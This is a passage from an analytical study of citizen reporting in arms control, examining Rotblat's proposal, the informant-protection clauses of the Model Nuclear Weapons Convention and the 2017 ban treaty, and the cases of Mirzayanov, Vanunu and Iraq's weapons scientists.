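Melman asked three teams of civilians to plan ways of evading an inspection system. One team concluded that hiding weapons while disarmament was still under way was most likely to succeed, and Melman agreed. Rotblat answered that even a hidden arsenal needs specialists to maintain it. That is true, but it need not take many, because keeping old warheads takes fewer people than building new ones. His argument is much stronger against a state that sets out to rebuild its arsenal than against one that never gave up its last few bombs.

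To report a violation, workers must also understand what they are working on. Portnoy thought that few workers in a closed society might realize what they were helping to make. He wanted the agency to advertise signs of prohibited work, such as parts machined to unusual tolerances, in technical journals. Rotblat wanted scientists' organizations to watch for violations by keeping a register of experts and noting who changed jobs or stopped publishing. He claimed that they could do this without appearing to spy on colleagues, though many colleagues would surely disagree.

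### Objections that Rotblat answered

Rotblat thought that one of the hardest problems was that people who reported violations would seem disloyal. He believed they would feel less like traitors if the law required them to report, and he hoped that education would add a loyalty to mankind to their existing loyalties to family, profession and nation. He complained that governments punish those who put humanity first, citing the exiled Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, the imprisoned Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu and the Rosenbergs, whom the United States executed. The Rosenbergs weaken his case because a court had convicted them of conspiring to pass secrets to a rival government, which is what opponents of citizen reporting fear. Portnoy appealed to patriotism instead, arguing that if the treaty benefits the country, reporting a breach also serves the country.

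False reports were another danger, and a government planning to cheat might send them deliberately to discredit the system. Rotblat proposed that the agency ignore anonymous reports, investigate the informant's good faith before acting and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would stop many hoaxes but also shut out the most frightened informants, for whom Bohn had designed his anonymous calls. Rotblat admitted that the problem needed more study. He was also wary of Szilard's reward because money might encourage false reports.

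Portnoy saw the European Commission of Human Rights as an encouraging precedent. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and dismissed about 95 per cent without involving the governments concerned. But he wanted the agency to send reports about one country to its adversary, which could compare them with its own satellite pictures and intelligence. He conceded that this might disclose legitimate secrets. It would also make every informant a source for a rival power, so a charge of spying would look reasonable.

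Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example of a dictatorship. If Iraq refused to join a treaty that nearly everyone else had signed, other states would assume that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, where citizens could report violations. Citizens might still be afraid to use these offices, since the police could watch the door. Melman had been more pessimistic, thinking that inspectors in the Soviet bloc might have to work without much public help, although their presence might slowly change that. Portnoy cites two writers who argued instead that the autocratic Soviet system was likely to produce many more informants than the West.

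Rotblat had a better answer to the complaint about sovereignty, writing that every treaty gives up some of it and that Britain had already accepted that European law took precedence over its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began to sign in January 1993, partly supported his view because it required members to pass penal laws, but it did not require them to protect informants. Rotblat wanted negotiators to test his clause in every future treaty, and a model nuclear weapons convention adopted the idea in 1997.

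### What developed instead

Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, who organized a workshop on Rotblat's proposal at Princeton University in 2023, are sympathetic to it but critical of a newer practice with a similar name, in which private groups study satellite pictures and other public sources for signs of nuclear activity. Most of these groups are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that Washington and its allies already suspect. Each suspicious picture leads to press reports, calls for an investigation and more pictures. The three authors think this may deepen the insecurity that leads states to arm.

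Rotblat wanted citizens to report on their own governments, under a law that those governments had accepted. An analyst in California who studies a building in Iran owes the Iranian state no loyalty and runs none of the risks that a reporter-protection clause addresses. Satellite pictures can show a new building, but most of the people who know its purpose work inside it, and they are as exposed to retaliation as insiders were in 1958. According to the Princeton authors, monitoring that does not aim to hold one's own government to account may spread distrust among publics and governments.

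## The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention and the 2017 ban treaty

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to conclude the negotiations. A group of lawyers, doctors and scientists then wrote a treaty to show governments what the result might look like. Their Model Nuclear Weapons Convention has one clause that makes prohibited work an individual crime and another that protects people who report it. The protection clause is far more detailed than the one Joseph Rotblat had sketched a few years earlier.

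In *Taking the Law Seriously*, Weiss (2011) gives a drafter's account of how the model convention was written. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group, convened the drafters together with international associations of lawyers, physicians, and engineers and scientists. The drafters met repeatedly over several months, and some played sceptics, which led to heated arguments. They wanted to show that such a treaty was feasible, not to produce a text that governments could sign as it stood. They released the model convention in April 1997, and at Costa Rica's request the United Nations circulated it to all members that November.

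The model was revised in 2007. Costa Rica's *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007), a working paper for the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, presents the revised version as a guide to what a single treaty or a package of agreements would need. That December, Costa Rica and Malaysia asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate it. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) contains the text, with square brackets around wording the drafters had not agreed on. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, called the model "a good point of departure". In December 2009, 124 governments, including China, India and Pakistan, voted in the General Assembly for immediate talks on a nuclear weapons convention. Those talks never began, so no government has had to decide whether it could accept the model's clauses on individuals.

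The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would ban nuclear weapons and give the states that have them up to fifteen years to destroy them. A new Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, structured like the OPCW, would verify the destruction.

### The crimes and the courts

Article I of the model convention lists acts that "are crimes" and holds persons, including companies, responsible for them whatever their position, residence or citizenship. The crimes include developing, producing, keeping, threatening to use or using nuclear weapons, as well as attempting any of these acts or helping someone else to commit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to create offences, but the model would also create them itself.

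The definitions are broad. Nuclear testing includes computer simulation. A threat to use nuclear weapons includes maintaining an earlier policy that creates the impression that a state may use them, so a defence minister who left an old deterrence doctrine in place could be committing a crime. The list does not require knowledge or intent. National parliaments and courts would probably add such a requirement, but it might differ between countries.

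The drafters disagreed about research. Article I makes it a crime to fund nuclear weapons research, and the words "or conduct" are in brackets. Datan, Ware and colleagues (1999) explain in *Security and Survival* that they suggested a ban on funding because a direct ban on research might be impossible in countries with a long history of it. In a comment in the book, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that any treaty could stop scientists from thinking about a subject so close to academic physics. He thought a treaty could verifiably ban only large experiments, such as nuclear tests. Jacqueline Cabasso and Andrew Lichterman of the Western States Legal Foundation supported the ban on funding, arguing that nobody has to pay people to design weapons of mass destruction. A funding ban is easier to enforce because proving what a physicist was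 thinking about is much harder than proving who signed a grant.

Article VI requires each state to extend its criminal law so that it can try, extradite and punish people for these crimes. The same paragraph requires "all necessary protection" for people who report violations. Weiss thought requiring every state to legislate might go too far, because treaties take effect in monist countries without a statute. But Article I sets no sentences, so monist states would need criminal laws too.

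Article VII first requires a state to try any accused citizen or resident it finds on its territory. If the state is unable or unwilling, it must surrender her to the International Criminal Court, provided that the court has jurisdiction. If she is in another member state, that state must try her, extradite her to the place of the crime or, on similar conditions, surrender her to the court. In the 1999 version, the references to the court were still in brackets.

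Datan, Hill and colleagues (2007) go further in their commentary in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, claiming that the treaty would let any state prosecute anyone for nuclear weapons work anywhere. Weiss was less confident in the text. He asked whether the accused would go free if the International Criminal Court refused a case or had no jurisdiction over it. The court would normally have no jurisdiction over someone who had only built a nuclear weapon, as with chemical weapons. Weiss wanted to let any member state try a suspect if neither the state where the crime took place nor the state that made the arrest had done so, as long as the arresting state was willing to hand the suspect over. This would help only once the suspect had left the country that ordered the weapon.

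He also pointed out that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would apparently be a crime as soon as the treaty came into force, even though some states could keep a number of them for another fifteen years.

The model convention is stricter than the Harvard Sussex draft on chemical and biological weapons, which lets prosecutors drop a case as they would any other. Under the model, a person accused of a crime "shall be" tried, extradited or surrendered, but the text does not specify whose accusation is enough. Read literally, it would let a rival government force a trial by accusing someone, although the accused would have the right to a fair hearing.

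### A duty that overrides secrecy

Under Article VII, people "shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency". This duty takes precedence over any obligation of secrecy in national security laws or employment contracts. It would have given an informant the defence that the House of Lords refused to David Shayler, the former MI5 officer. If a country had written the clause into its law, its courts could not convict an employee for telling the Agency where a warhead was hidden, even if he had signed secrecy undertakings. The clause covers only what he tells the Agency, so he could still go to prison for giving the same facts to a newspaper.

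Failure to report is not among the crimes in Article I, so the duty carries no penalty and is mainly useful as a defence for people who do report. Lewis Bohn's plan of the 1950s would have punished failure to report. The duty also applies to companies, so a supplier that realized what its parts were for would have to report its customer. Article VI requires states to include the treaty's requirements in the training of relevant personnel, so laboratory staff would at least learn that the duty exists.

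Governments would object that the override has no limits. An employee does not have to raise the matter with a superior first or leave out details the Agency does not need, so a report on a hidden warhead might well describe its design. Datan and colleagues concede that relying heavily on citizens makes the nuclear complex more open, which could spread knowledge of weapons if the information is poorly protected.

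Another paragraph, entirely in brackets, would keep reports confidential until formal charges are filed, unless an investigation requires disclosure. Confidentiality would end just when the accused had the strongest motive to find the informant. If the state itself were the violator, charges might never be filed, and the report could stay confidential indefinitely.

Without this paragraph the informant would be in a worse position, because Article V of the model treats citizen reporting as part of the verification system and gives all member states, including the informant's own, access to information the Agency obtains through it. There is an exception for confidential matters unrelated to the treaty.

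### Protection at home

The protections cover anyone who reports a "suspected" violation by a person or a state. An informant who made an honest mistake would therefore still be protected, a point that Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had left unclear. Informants keep their full civil and political rights, and states must ensure that no one loses rights or privileges for reporting. A security clearance is presumably such a privilege. If so, the rule would prevent an easy form of retaliation, since a laboratory can end a weapons scientist's career by withdrawing his clearance.

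Anyone who gives information to the Agency or a national authority "cannot be arrested, prosecuted or tried on account thereof". The drafters could not agree whether to limit this immunity to people who act in good faith. The limit would let the police arrest an informant and leave him to prove his motives later, which would defeat much of the immunity's purpose. Without it, a person who sent the Agency a forged document could claim immunity. Denying immunity only for deliberate lies, and requiring the state to prove them, would probably have been better than either option.

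The model convention bars employers from discriminating against employees or job applicants who opposed a suspected violation, reported it or helped an investigation. The wording closely resembles the ban on retaliation in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its ban covers private firms, which Clark and Sohn's ban on penalties by nations might not have done, and it protects a scientist who complained only to her manager. American courts can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay lost wages, but the model specifies no remedy, so each state would have to provide one under its general duty to protect informants.

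### The appeal to the Agency

A government may punish an informant in spite of these rules, or its courts may find that the rules do not apply. The model therefore allows any person who has suffered a "national decision" because of information given to the Agency to appeal to the Agency. It leaves the time limit for appeals blank and provides that the Agency's decision "shall be final."

This is probably the hardest provision for a state to accept, because it would let an international body overrule the country's highest court in a case about the country's own military secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let even a ruling of the International Court of Justice displace Texas law without an act of Congress, and many other countries would probably have to amend their constitutions to accept the provision. The European Court of Human Rights can find that a state has violated a person's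 rights and award compensation, but it cannot annul a national judgment.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention also does little to make the appeal look fair, since it does not specify which part of the Agency would hear it or under what procedure. The Agency's Executive Council would have 44 member states, including every nuclear weapons state that had joined, and would decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. If it heard the appeal, the state that had imprisoned the informant might have a vote. The other main candidates, the Technical Secretariat (a body of officials) and the annual conference of all the parties, are not courts either.

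Independent judges would be easier to accept if they had a narrower task, such as deciding only whether the state had punished someone for reporting. Removing the appeal altogether would leave the informant dependent on the courts of the state he had reported, which that state might control.

### Asylum, money and confession

The Agency and all the parties must protect anyone who reports a violation to the Agency. A person who is in danger where he lives also has a right of asylum "in all other States Parties". This improves on Clark and Sohn's plan, which relied on the United Nations for asylum. It would also be a large concession by governments, which normally decide whom to admit. The model has no rule on who judges whether the danger is real, and a government could fear that people would submit flimsy reports to obtain residence.

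The paragraph also leaves gaps in the informant's protection. It covers a person "reporting a violation", not a suspected violation, so a government that read this strictly could turn away someone whose honest report had proved wrong. The model also does not promise asylum to the informant's family or give him a right to leave his country, both of which Szilard's story had dealt with.

The model convention includes a much weaker form of Szilard's reward. A bracketed sentence would let the Executive Council award money for important information, but it does not set an amount or entitle the informant to payment.

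The last paragraph deals with informants who are also offenders. Someone who voluntarily admits a violation to the Agency before it hears of it from another source "may be exempt from punishment". The Agency must consider how serious the violation is and whether its consequences can still be avoided or reversed. The possible exemption gives each member of a secret team a reason to report before a colleague does. Competition authorities make a similar offer to the first cartel member to confess.

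The incentive is weaker than it looks, because the scientist has to confess before he knows whether the Agency will exempt him, and he has to confess to the Agency itself. Vladimir Pasechnik, who took his knowledge of the Soviet biological program to British intelligence, would not have qualified under a similar clause if Britain had passed on the information before he did. Weiss objected that the paragraph would give the Agency judicial power, or at least a prosecutor's power, which he called "rather unusual". An exemption would offer little protection unless every member state ordered its prosecutors to respect it.

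### The drafters' doubts

Datan and colleagues leave open whether the provisions would encourage people to report a violation by their own state and protect them from it. They mention the common objection that informants in totalitarian countries run a high risk unless they can report anonymously. The model convention does not forbid anonymous reports, but it provides no channel for them.

They describe American protections for informants as "moderately effective", because some people have got their jobs back and won damages, and contrast them with the treatment of informants in Israel and Russia. They wrongly say that Alexandr Nikitin, a former Russian naval officer who wrote about nuclear waste from submarines, received a long prison sentence. He spent about ten months in detention, and a court acquitted him in 1999. His case still supports their point, since the acquittal came almost four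 years after his arrest.

Some critics compared the plan to "Big Brother", with citizens watching each other and the state watching everyone. In both editions the drafters reply that they want openness and trust in science. This is not a very good answer to people who would have a legal duty to report "any violations", including those of their colleagues. A better answer is that the reports go to an international agency, not the police, and that nobody is punished for staying silent.

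If a state refused to honour any of these rights, the Agency could restrict that state's own rights under the treaty or suspend nuclear assistance, but ultimate authority would remain with the UN Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states have a veto. Some commentators wanted to send such cases to the General Assembly instead. The model forbids withdrawal, so a state could not lawfully cancel its informants' rights by leaving the treaty.

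Nobody would have these rights until the treaty came into force. All the nuclear weapons states would have to ratify it first, along with every state that has a nuclear weapons program outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and at least forty others with nuclear reactors or programs. A single nuclear-armed state could therefore keep the treaty from coming into force.

### The treaty of 2017

In 2017, states without nuclear weapons negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations in about four weeks of talks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, and it entered into force in January 2021.

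Article 5 of the 2017 treaty requires each party to take "all appropriate legal, administrative and other measures, including the imposition of penal sanctions", to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by persons, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control. The wording is almost identical to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and firmer than Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not expressly require states to punish their citizens for prohibited activities abroad. It also has no rules on extradition.

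This omission matters because the people who make nuclear weapons work in countries outside the treaty. Ireland, for example, is a party and in 2019 passed a law to carry out the treaty. An Irish physicist who joined an American weapons laboratory in New Mexico would be doing work that the treaty forbids Ireland to do or to assist. Whether Article 5 obliges Ireland to punish her depends on whether she remains "under its jurisdiction" while she is there. The United States would have no reason to extradite her, because her work is lawful there. She would be guilty under Article I of the model wherever she worked.

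The 2017 treaty does not protect people who report violations. Most of the model's protections need an agency to receive reports, hear appeals and forgive those who confess, and the new treaty did not create one. A nuclear-armed state that joins must cooperate with a "competent international authority" that the parties are to designate to verify that the state's weapons program is gone. Other parties rely on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

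The ban treaty could still have included a short clause protecting informants. The model's Article VI requires this protection in a single sentence, and a similar sentence in Article 5 of the ban treaty would have needed no new institution. Most of the negotiating states could have accepted it easily, since they had no nuclear weapons to hide. The clause would have protected few people at first, because the treaty does not bind countries that have not joined, so a scientist in one of them cannot report a breach of it by his government. The clause would become important if a party secretly began a weapons program, or if a nuclear-armed state joined and secretly kept some warheads.

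As the last round of talks approached, Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser argued in the journal *Arms Control Today* that the treaty should address verification. Inspectors would find it hardest to show that a state's list of its weapons was complete. They could count the listed warheads and watch them being destroyed, but an unlisted warhead might be known only to its guards. Rotblat had proposed citizen reporting to deal with this problem.

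The parties have since dealt with other parts of verification. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, they decided that any nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons within ten years. They also set up a Scientific Advisory Group, and Mian became one of its chairs. Neither decision gives informants legal protection.

The parties to the 2017 treaty would not need a new treaty to protect people who report violations. Article 5 requires "other measures" to prevent violations, and a meeting of the parties could agree that these include such protection. Any party could also protect these people in its own law. An amendment would need the votes of two-thirds of the parties and would bind only those that ratified it.

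## Weapons scientists who spoke: Mirzayanov, Vanunu and Iraq's scientists

No weapons scientist has been able to rely on a treaty clause that protects people who report prohibited work, so the best evidence of what such a clause could achieve comes from people who had to decide whether to speak without one. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov and the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu went to newspapers, and their governments prosecuted them. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to interview scientists abroad and bring their families out with them, but the inspectors never used it.

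### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov worked for about thirty years in Soviet weapons research and headed the counterintelligence department of a secret chemical institute in Moscow. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that Russia had tested the world's most powerful binary weapon, a type that mixes two chemicals to form a nerve agent. The Security Ministry, successor to the KGB's internal security arm, seized both men on 22 October. It let Fedorov go the same day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* attributes his lighter treatment to the fact that he had never signed a secrecy pledge. Mirzayanov spent 11 days in prison and then had to stay in Russia.

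Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with disclosing state secrets. The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets* gives the penalty as two to five years in prison, though some reporters put the maximum at eight. But chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when he published. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them in March 1993, five months after the arrest, in an order that was itself top secret. Mirzayanov obtained the order while preparing his defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994).

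Mirzayanov's trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, weeks after Russia had adopted a constitution that barred prosecution under unpublished laws. The three judges rejected all his motions. He refused to take part, and the authorities jailed him again until 22 February. On 11 March the acting prosecutor general closed the case on the ground that he had committed no crime, as the Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* records. David Wise, an American writer on intelligence, attributed the closure largely to Western pressure in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (1994). The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, had said it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity "contrary to a treaty obligation".

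Pickering's legal argument was weaker than it sounded. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, four months after the article appeared, and ratified it only in 1997. Between those dates, it had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose but did not have to carry out its articles. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the work may not have broken any earlier agreement either, because Russia had not specifically promised to stop developing chemical weapons.

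A reporter-protection clause in the convention would therefore have come too late for Mirzayanov, and the verification agency did not yet exist. Negotiators could solve part of this problem, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply some of a treaty's provisions before it enters into force. Protection for informants would be a good one to apply early, because a state that wants to hide a weapon would do so before its first declarations are due. Mirzayanov believed that the program's managers wanted to keep the new weapon secret so that they would never have to destroy it.

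Under a clause like the one in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which lifts secrecy only for reports to the agency, prosecutors could still have charged Mirzayanov over the newspaper article. He would also have faced the same judges, who had rejected an argument based on their own constitution. But a prosecutor eventually dropped the case, apparently under foreign pressure, and a clause could have strengthened that pressure. Other parties could have called the prosecution a breach of the treaty, whereas the Americans could only call it strange, and the case might not have lasted seventeen months.

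Mirzayanov had also lost his job, and his family lived on small grants from human rights groups. A ban on retaliation might not have covered the dismissal, since Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* reports that the institute fired him for his activities in the democracy movement before he wrote the article. Waller (2016), in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an essay from late 1993, instead presents the dismissal as a result of his going to the press.

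After prosecutors dropped the charges, Mirzayanov sued them, the institute and the Federal Counterintelligence Service for 40 million rubles. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* quotes an observer who thought it was probably the first such case about civil and political liberties. But a court later overturned his award, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. The district court had already excused the counterintelligence service because it was not responsible for what its predecessor, the Security Ministry, had done. A treaty clause could ensure that informants have a defendant to sue by requiring each state to accept such compensation claims itself. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in 1996.

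### Immunity without a job

Two other Russians who spoke about the program had some immunity from prosecution because they held elected office. Vladimir Uglev, one of the chief designers of the binary weapons, sat on the council of the closed city of Shikhany. In early 1993, after Russia had signed the convention, he described fifteen years of the work in the magazine *Novoe Vremya*. According to Waller, Uglev lost his post as a senior scientist, and the Security Ministry opened a criminal investigation despite his immunity.

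Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer, blamed his ruined health on a 1982 test in which the army exposed him to a chemical agent. After he won a seat on the city council of nearby Volsk and criticized the chemical weapons establishment, the army expelled him and took away his pension. His immunity protected him from prosecution, but three days after he defended Mirzayanov and Uglev at a conference in February 1993, the heads of his old laboratory asked their staff to urge the council to lift it. The laboratory heads reported that every scientist had voted against him, while his supporters said that 800 of 1,100 had voted for him.

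These cases suggest that a treaty should not leave decisions about immunity to a body that the informant's employer can influence. After a laboratory accident poisoned a third chemist, Andrei Zheleznyakov, the authorities gave him a pension on condition that he keep quiet, and he did so for five years. A ban on dismissing informants would not have helped him, since he had already retired, but the model convention's rule that the duty to report overrides secrecy agreements might have.

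Waller wanted the United States to fund the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons only if Russia respected the scientists' legal rights, including their freedom to leave the country. Russia was asking for hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, so this condition would have given it a reason to protect them. The same condition would have no effect on a country that doesn't need foreign money.

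### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear weapons research plant. In 1986 he gave *The Sunday Times* of London an account of the weapons program. That September, Israeli agents abducted him in Rome and smuggled him home. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. According to Amnesty International UK, he served the whole term, the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement.

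His punishment effectively continued after his release in April 2004. Amnesty International (2010) reports that officials considered detaining him without trial, but the attorney general rejected this as illegal. They instead used a repeatedly renewed order that forbade him to leave the country, visit foreign embassies or communicate with foreigners. Human Rights Watch (2004) said the restrictions breached basic principles of due process. In 2009 a court convicted him of unauthorized meetings with foreigners, including journalists and his Norwegian girlfriend, and sentenced him to community service. Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reports that he refused, saying he feared assault, and went back to prison in May 2010.

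Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons did not violate the treaty, and a protection clause in it would not have bound Israel's courts. Only a promise of protection from other countries could have helped Vanunu, and he would have needed to use it in 1986, while he was free in Europe. Even the model convention's right of asylum might not have covered him, because it applies to people who report violations, and a state outside the treaty cannot violate it. Drafters could extend asylum to people who reveal banned weapons in countries that have not joined. But asylum would not have physically protected Vanunu in Rome unless the country that granted it had also provided guards. Abducting him there already violated Italy's sovereignty, and that did not stop the Israeli agents.

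After his release, Vanunu asked Norway for asylum, and Norway refused. Erna Solberg, the minister responsible for refugees, said that nobody could obtain asylum without applying in Norway itself. She also said that foreign policy considerations had determined the decision, according to Ynetnews' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request*. SpaceWar's *Israeli nuclear whistleblower still wants asylum in Norway* cites media reports that he had met all the conditions and that the immigration authorities turned him down at the government's request. He applied again in 2008, this time directly to the prime minister, but Ynetnews' *Mordechai Vanunu seeks asylum in Norway* reports that officials offered him no hope.

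The two reasons are compatible if ministers could have made an exception and chose not to. They seem to have had that power by 2013, when Norway rejected an asylum application from Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, sent through its embassy in Moscow. Norway's Ministry of Justice's *Comment on rejection of Snowden's application* (2013) states that only refugees in Norway or at its border have a right to asylum. But the ministry also considered whether national or foreign policy interests gave it a reason to intervene, and found that they did not.

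Vanunu could not get asylum in Norway because he had to be there to apply, and an Israeli order barred him from leaving Israel. A treaty clause could remove Norway's obstacle by requiring states to accept applications from abroad and issue travel papers. Norway in effect removed it in 2017, when Solberg was prime minister and Vanunu had a Norwegian wife. The Local's *Norway agrees to host Israeli nuclear whistleblower* (2017) reports that Norway agreed to admit him. Israel's foreign ministry replied that it would keep setting restrictions according to the danger he posed.

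Israel's main argument for restricting Vanunu would also be a problem for a clause that did bind the informant's state. Israel's High Court accepted that he might have more information when it upheld the restrictions, according to Israel Hayom's *High Court affirms restrictions on nuclear spy Mordechai Vanunu*. Nearly every informant from a secret program knows things he has not reported, some of which the state may legitimately keep secret. A government could therefore punish him for what he revealed while claiming to protect the remaining secrets. A fixed time limit on travel bans would make this harder, since a technician's knowledge of a plant goes out of date. Vanunu had been away from Dimona for more than thirty years when Norway agreed to take him.

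### Interviews under Resolution 1441

Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, went further than any of these national rules. It gave two inspection bodies the right to interview Iraqi officials and others without government observers, in Iraq or abroad, and to help interviewees and their families travel. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allows a state's representatives to attend its employees' interviews.

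Inspectors in the 1990s had learned a great deal from interviews, but Iraqi officials had visibly intimidated some of the interviewees. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, accepted that private interviews were necessary. But at a press conference in November 2002, he doubted that he could take people abroad if their government did not allow it, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, by the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war. The Inquiry also reports that British officials noted his concern that he might have to hold large families indefinitely, and that the American government admitted it had not thought all this through. The Christian Science Monitor's *Key factor* reports that Blix also said the UN would not "abduct" scientists or become a "defection agency".

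In his testimony to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Blix recalled asking American officials whether scientists would put relatives at home in danger by talking. They answered that each scientist could take up to a dozen people along. Blix thought a big Iraqi family might have many more. He never expected to learn much this way and suspected the Americans hoped for defectors.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was willing to interview Iraqi scientists abroad if he had assurances that they could get asylum or return safely (IAEA 2002). The agency also wanted the consent of the scientists and their families. Iraqis had good reason to doubt any promise of a safe return. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to inspectors. He went home the next year after receiving a pardon and was killed in an attack within days.

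The inspectors therefore began in Baghdad. UNMOVIC insisted that neither an official nor a tape recorder be present. It made very slow progress until the last weeks before the war:

| Date in 2003 | Iraqis whom UNMOVIC had asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | No private interviews |
| 28 February | 28 | Three agreed after first refusing |
| 7 March | 38 | Ten had accepted the terms, seven of them in the past week |
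| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 private interviews |

The first figure is from the IAEA (2003), the second from UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the third from the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March* and the last from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). In 2010 Blix recalled a lower number, perhaps fewer than ten.

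The IAEA interviewed 17 people on looser terms. The interviewees at first refused to appear without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation. According to the Iraq Inquiry, only two accepted a private, unrecorded interview. Blix said the IAEA had "caved in", but the agency reported that most of its interviews had significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Taped interviews may still be useful for checking technical details, but they are a poor way to learn secrets that could get the speaker killed.

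Neither body interviewed anyone outside Iraq. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that he intended to request such interviews shortly, and the IAEA had settled the arrangements before inspections stopped. Blix told the inquiry that he would probably have asked Iraq to order people to go. That might have helped the scientists a little, because someone who travels on government orders looks less disloyal than a volunteer, but they would still have had to explain on their return what they had said.

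### Why the scientists refused

Iraq's government claimed that the refusals were personal choices. MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process* (2003) quotes Hussam Mohammed Amin, who ran Iraq's weapons monitoring directorate, as saying that nobody was "prepared to go outside". The American deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, alleged that Saddam Hussein had ordered that any scientist who cooperated in an interview be killed along with their family, according to Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003). Wolfowitz was a leading advocate of war and his claim rested on unnamed sources, but scientists had reason to fear Saddam Hussein even without such an order.

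Blix thought Iraq's scientists wanted an official present so that they could show the authorities they had said nothing wrong. A tape could serve the same purpose. The inspectors assumed that Iraq had hidden recorders in the hotel rooms anyway, so an interview without a visible one protected the scientist less than it appeared to, because he could not be sure of secrecy and lost his proof of what he had said.

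After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in the 1990s. Blix concluded that the scientists had not refused private interviews in order to hide weapons, and suggested that officials might have been trying to spare them an awkward position. The refusals were poor evidence that Iraq was hiding anything, because a scientist with nothing to reveal might refuse out of fear. Such a scientist also had nothing to gain from an interview, since inspectors who expected to hear about weapons might not believe him.

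No protection inside Iraq would have worked. A law against retaliation would have depended on Saddam Hussein's courts and police, and the threat Wolfowitz described was murder, which Iraqi law already forbade. The resolution's right to private interviews failed for the same reason. Its right to interviews abroad could have worked, but it did not guarantee asylum, and an interview in Cyprus does little to protect a scientist who has to return to Iraq.

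After repeated requests from the inspectors, Iraq issued a limited criminal prohibition. A presidential decree of 14 February 2003 forbade people and companies in the "private and mixed sectors" to produce or import chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As UNMOVIC's report described it, the decree left out the state sector, which had run the weapons programs. Inspectors asked for clarification, but Blix later told the inquiry that he had never thought the issue important.

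### The American offer of residence

In October 2002 five arms control specialists, including David Albright and Frank von Hippel, argued that only a state could provide the missing guarantee, in a letter to senators published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). They wrote that American law allowed the government to protect no more than 100 weapons scientists and family members a year, which left room for only seven scientists if each brought a dozen relatives. The letter quoted Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectors, who thought that 100 green cards, which give permanent residence in the United States, would have let inspectors account for Iraq's weapons programs quickly.

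Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter had introduced a bill that month to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families. The Senate passed it by voice vote in November, according to Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven*, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. The Senate passed a second version on 20 March 2003, one day after the American attack began (Agres 2003, *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*). That version went to a House committee four days later and never became law.

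The second bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), covered a scientist's spouse, children, parents and any others whom the attorney general accepted, and they did not count towards the limit of 500. But it gave the scientist no right to enter. The attorney general would decide, without review by any court, whether the scientist's information was "critical and reliable", whether giving it had put him in danger and whether admitting him served the public interest. The scientist would have to waive most of his rights to contest deportation until he became a permanent resident.

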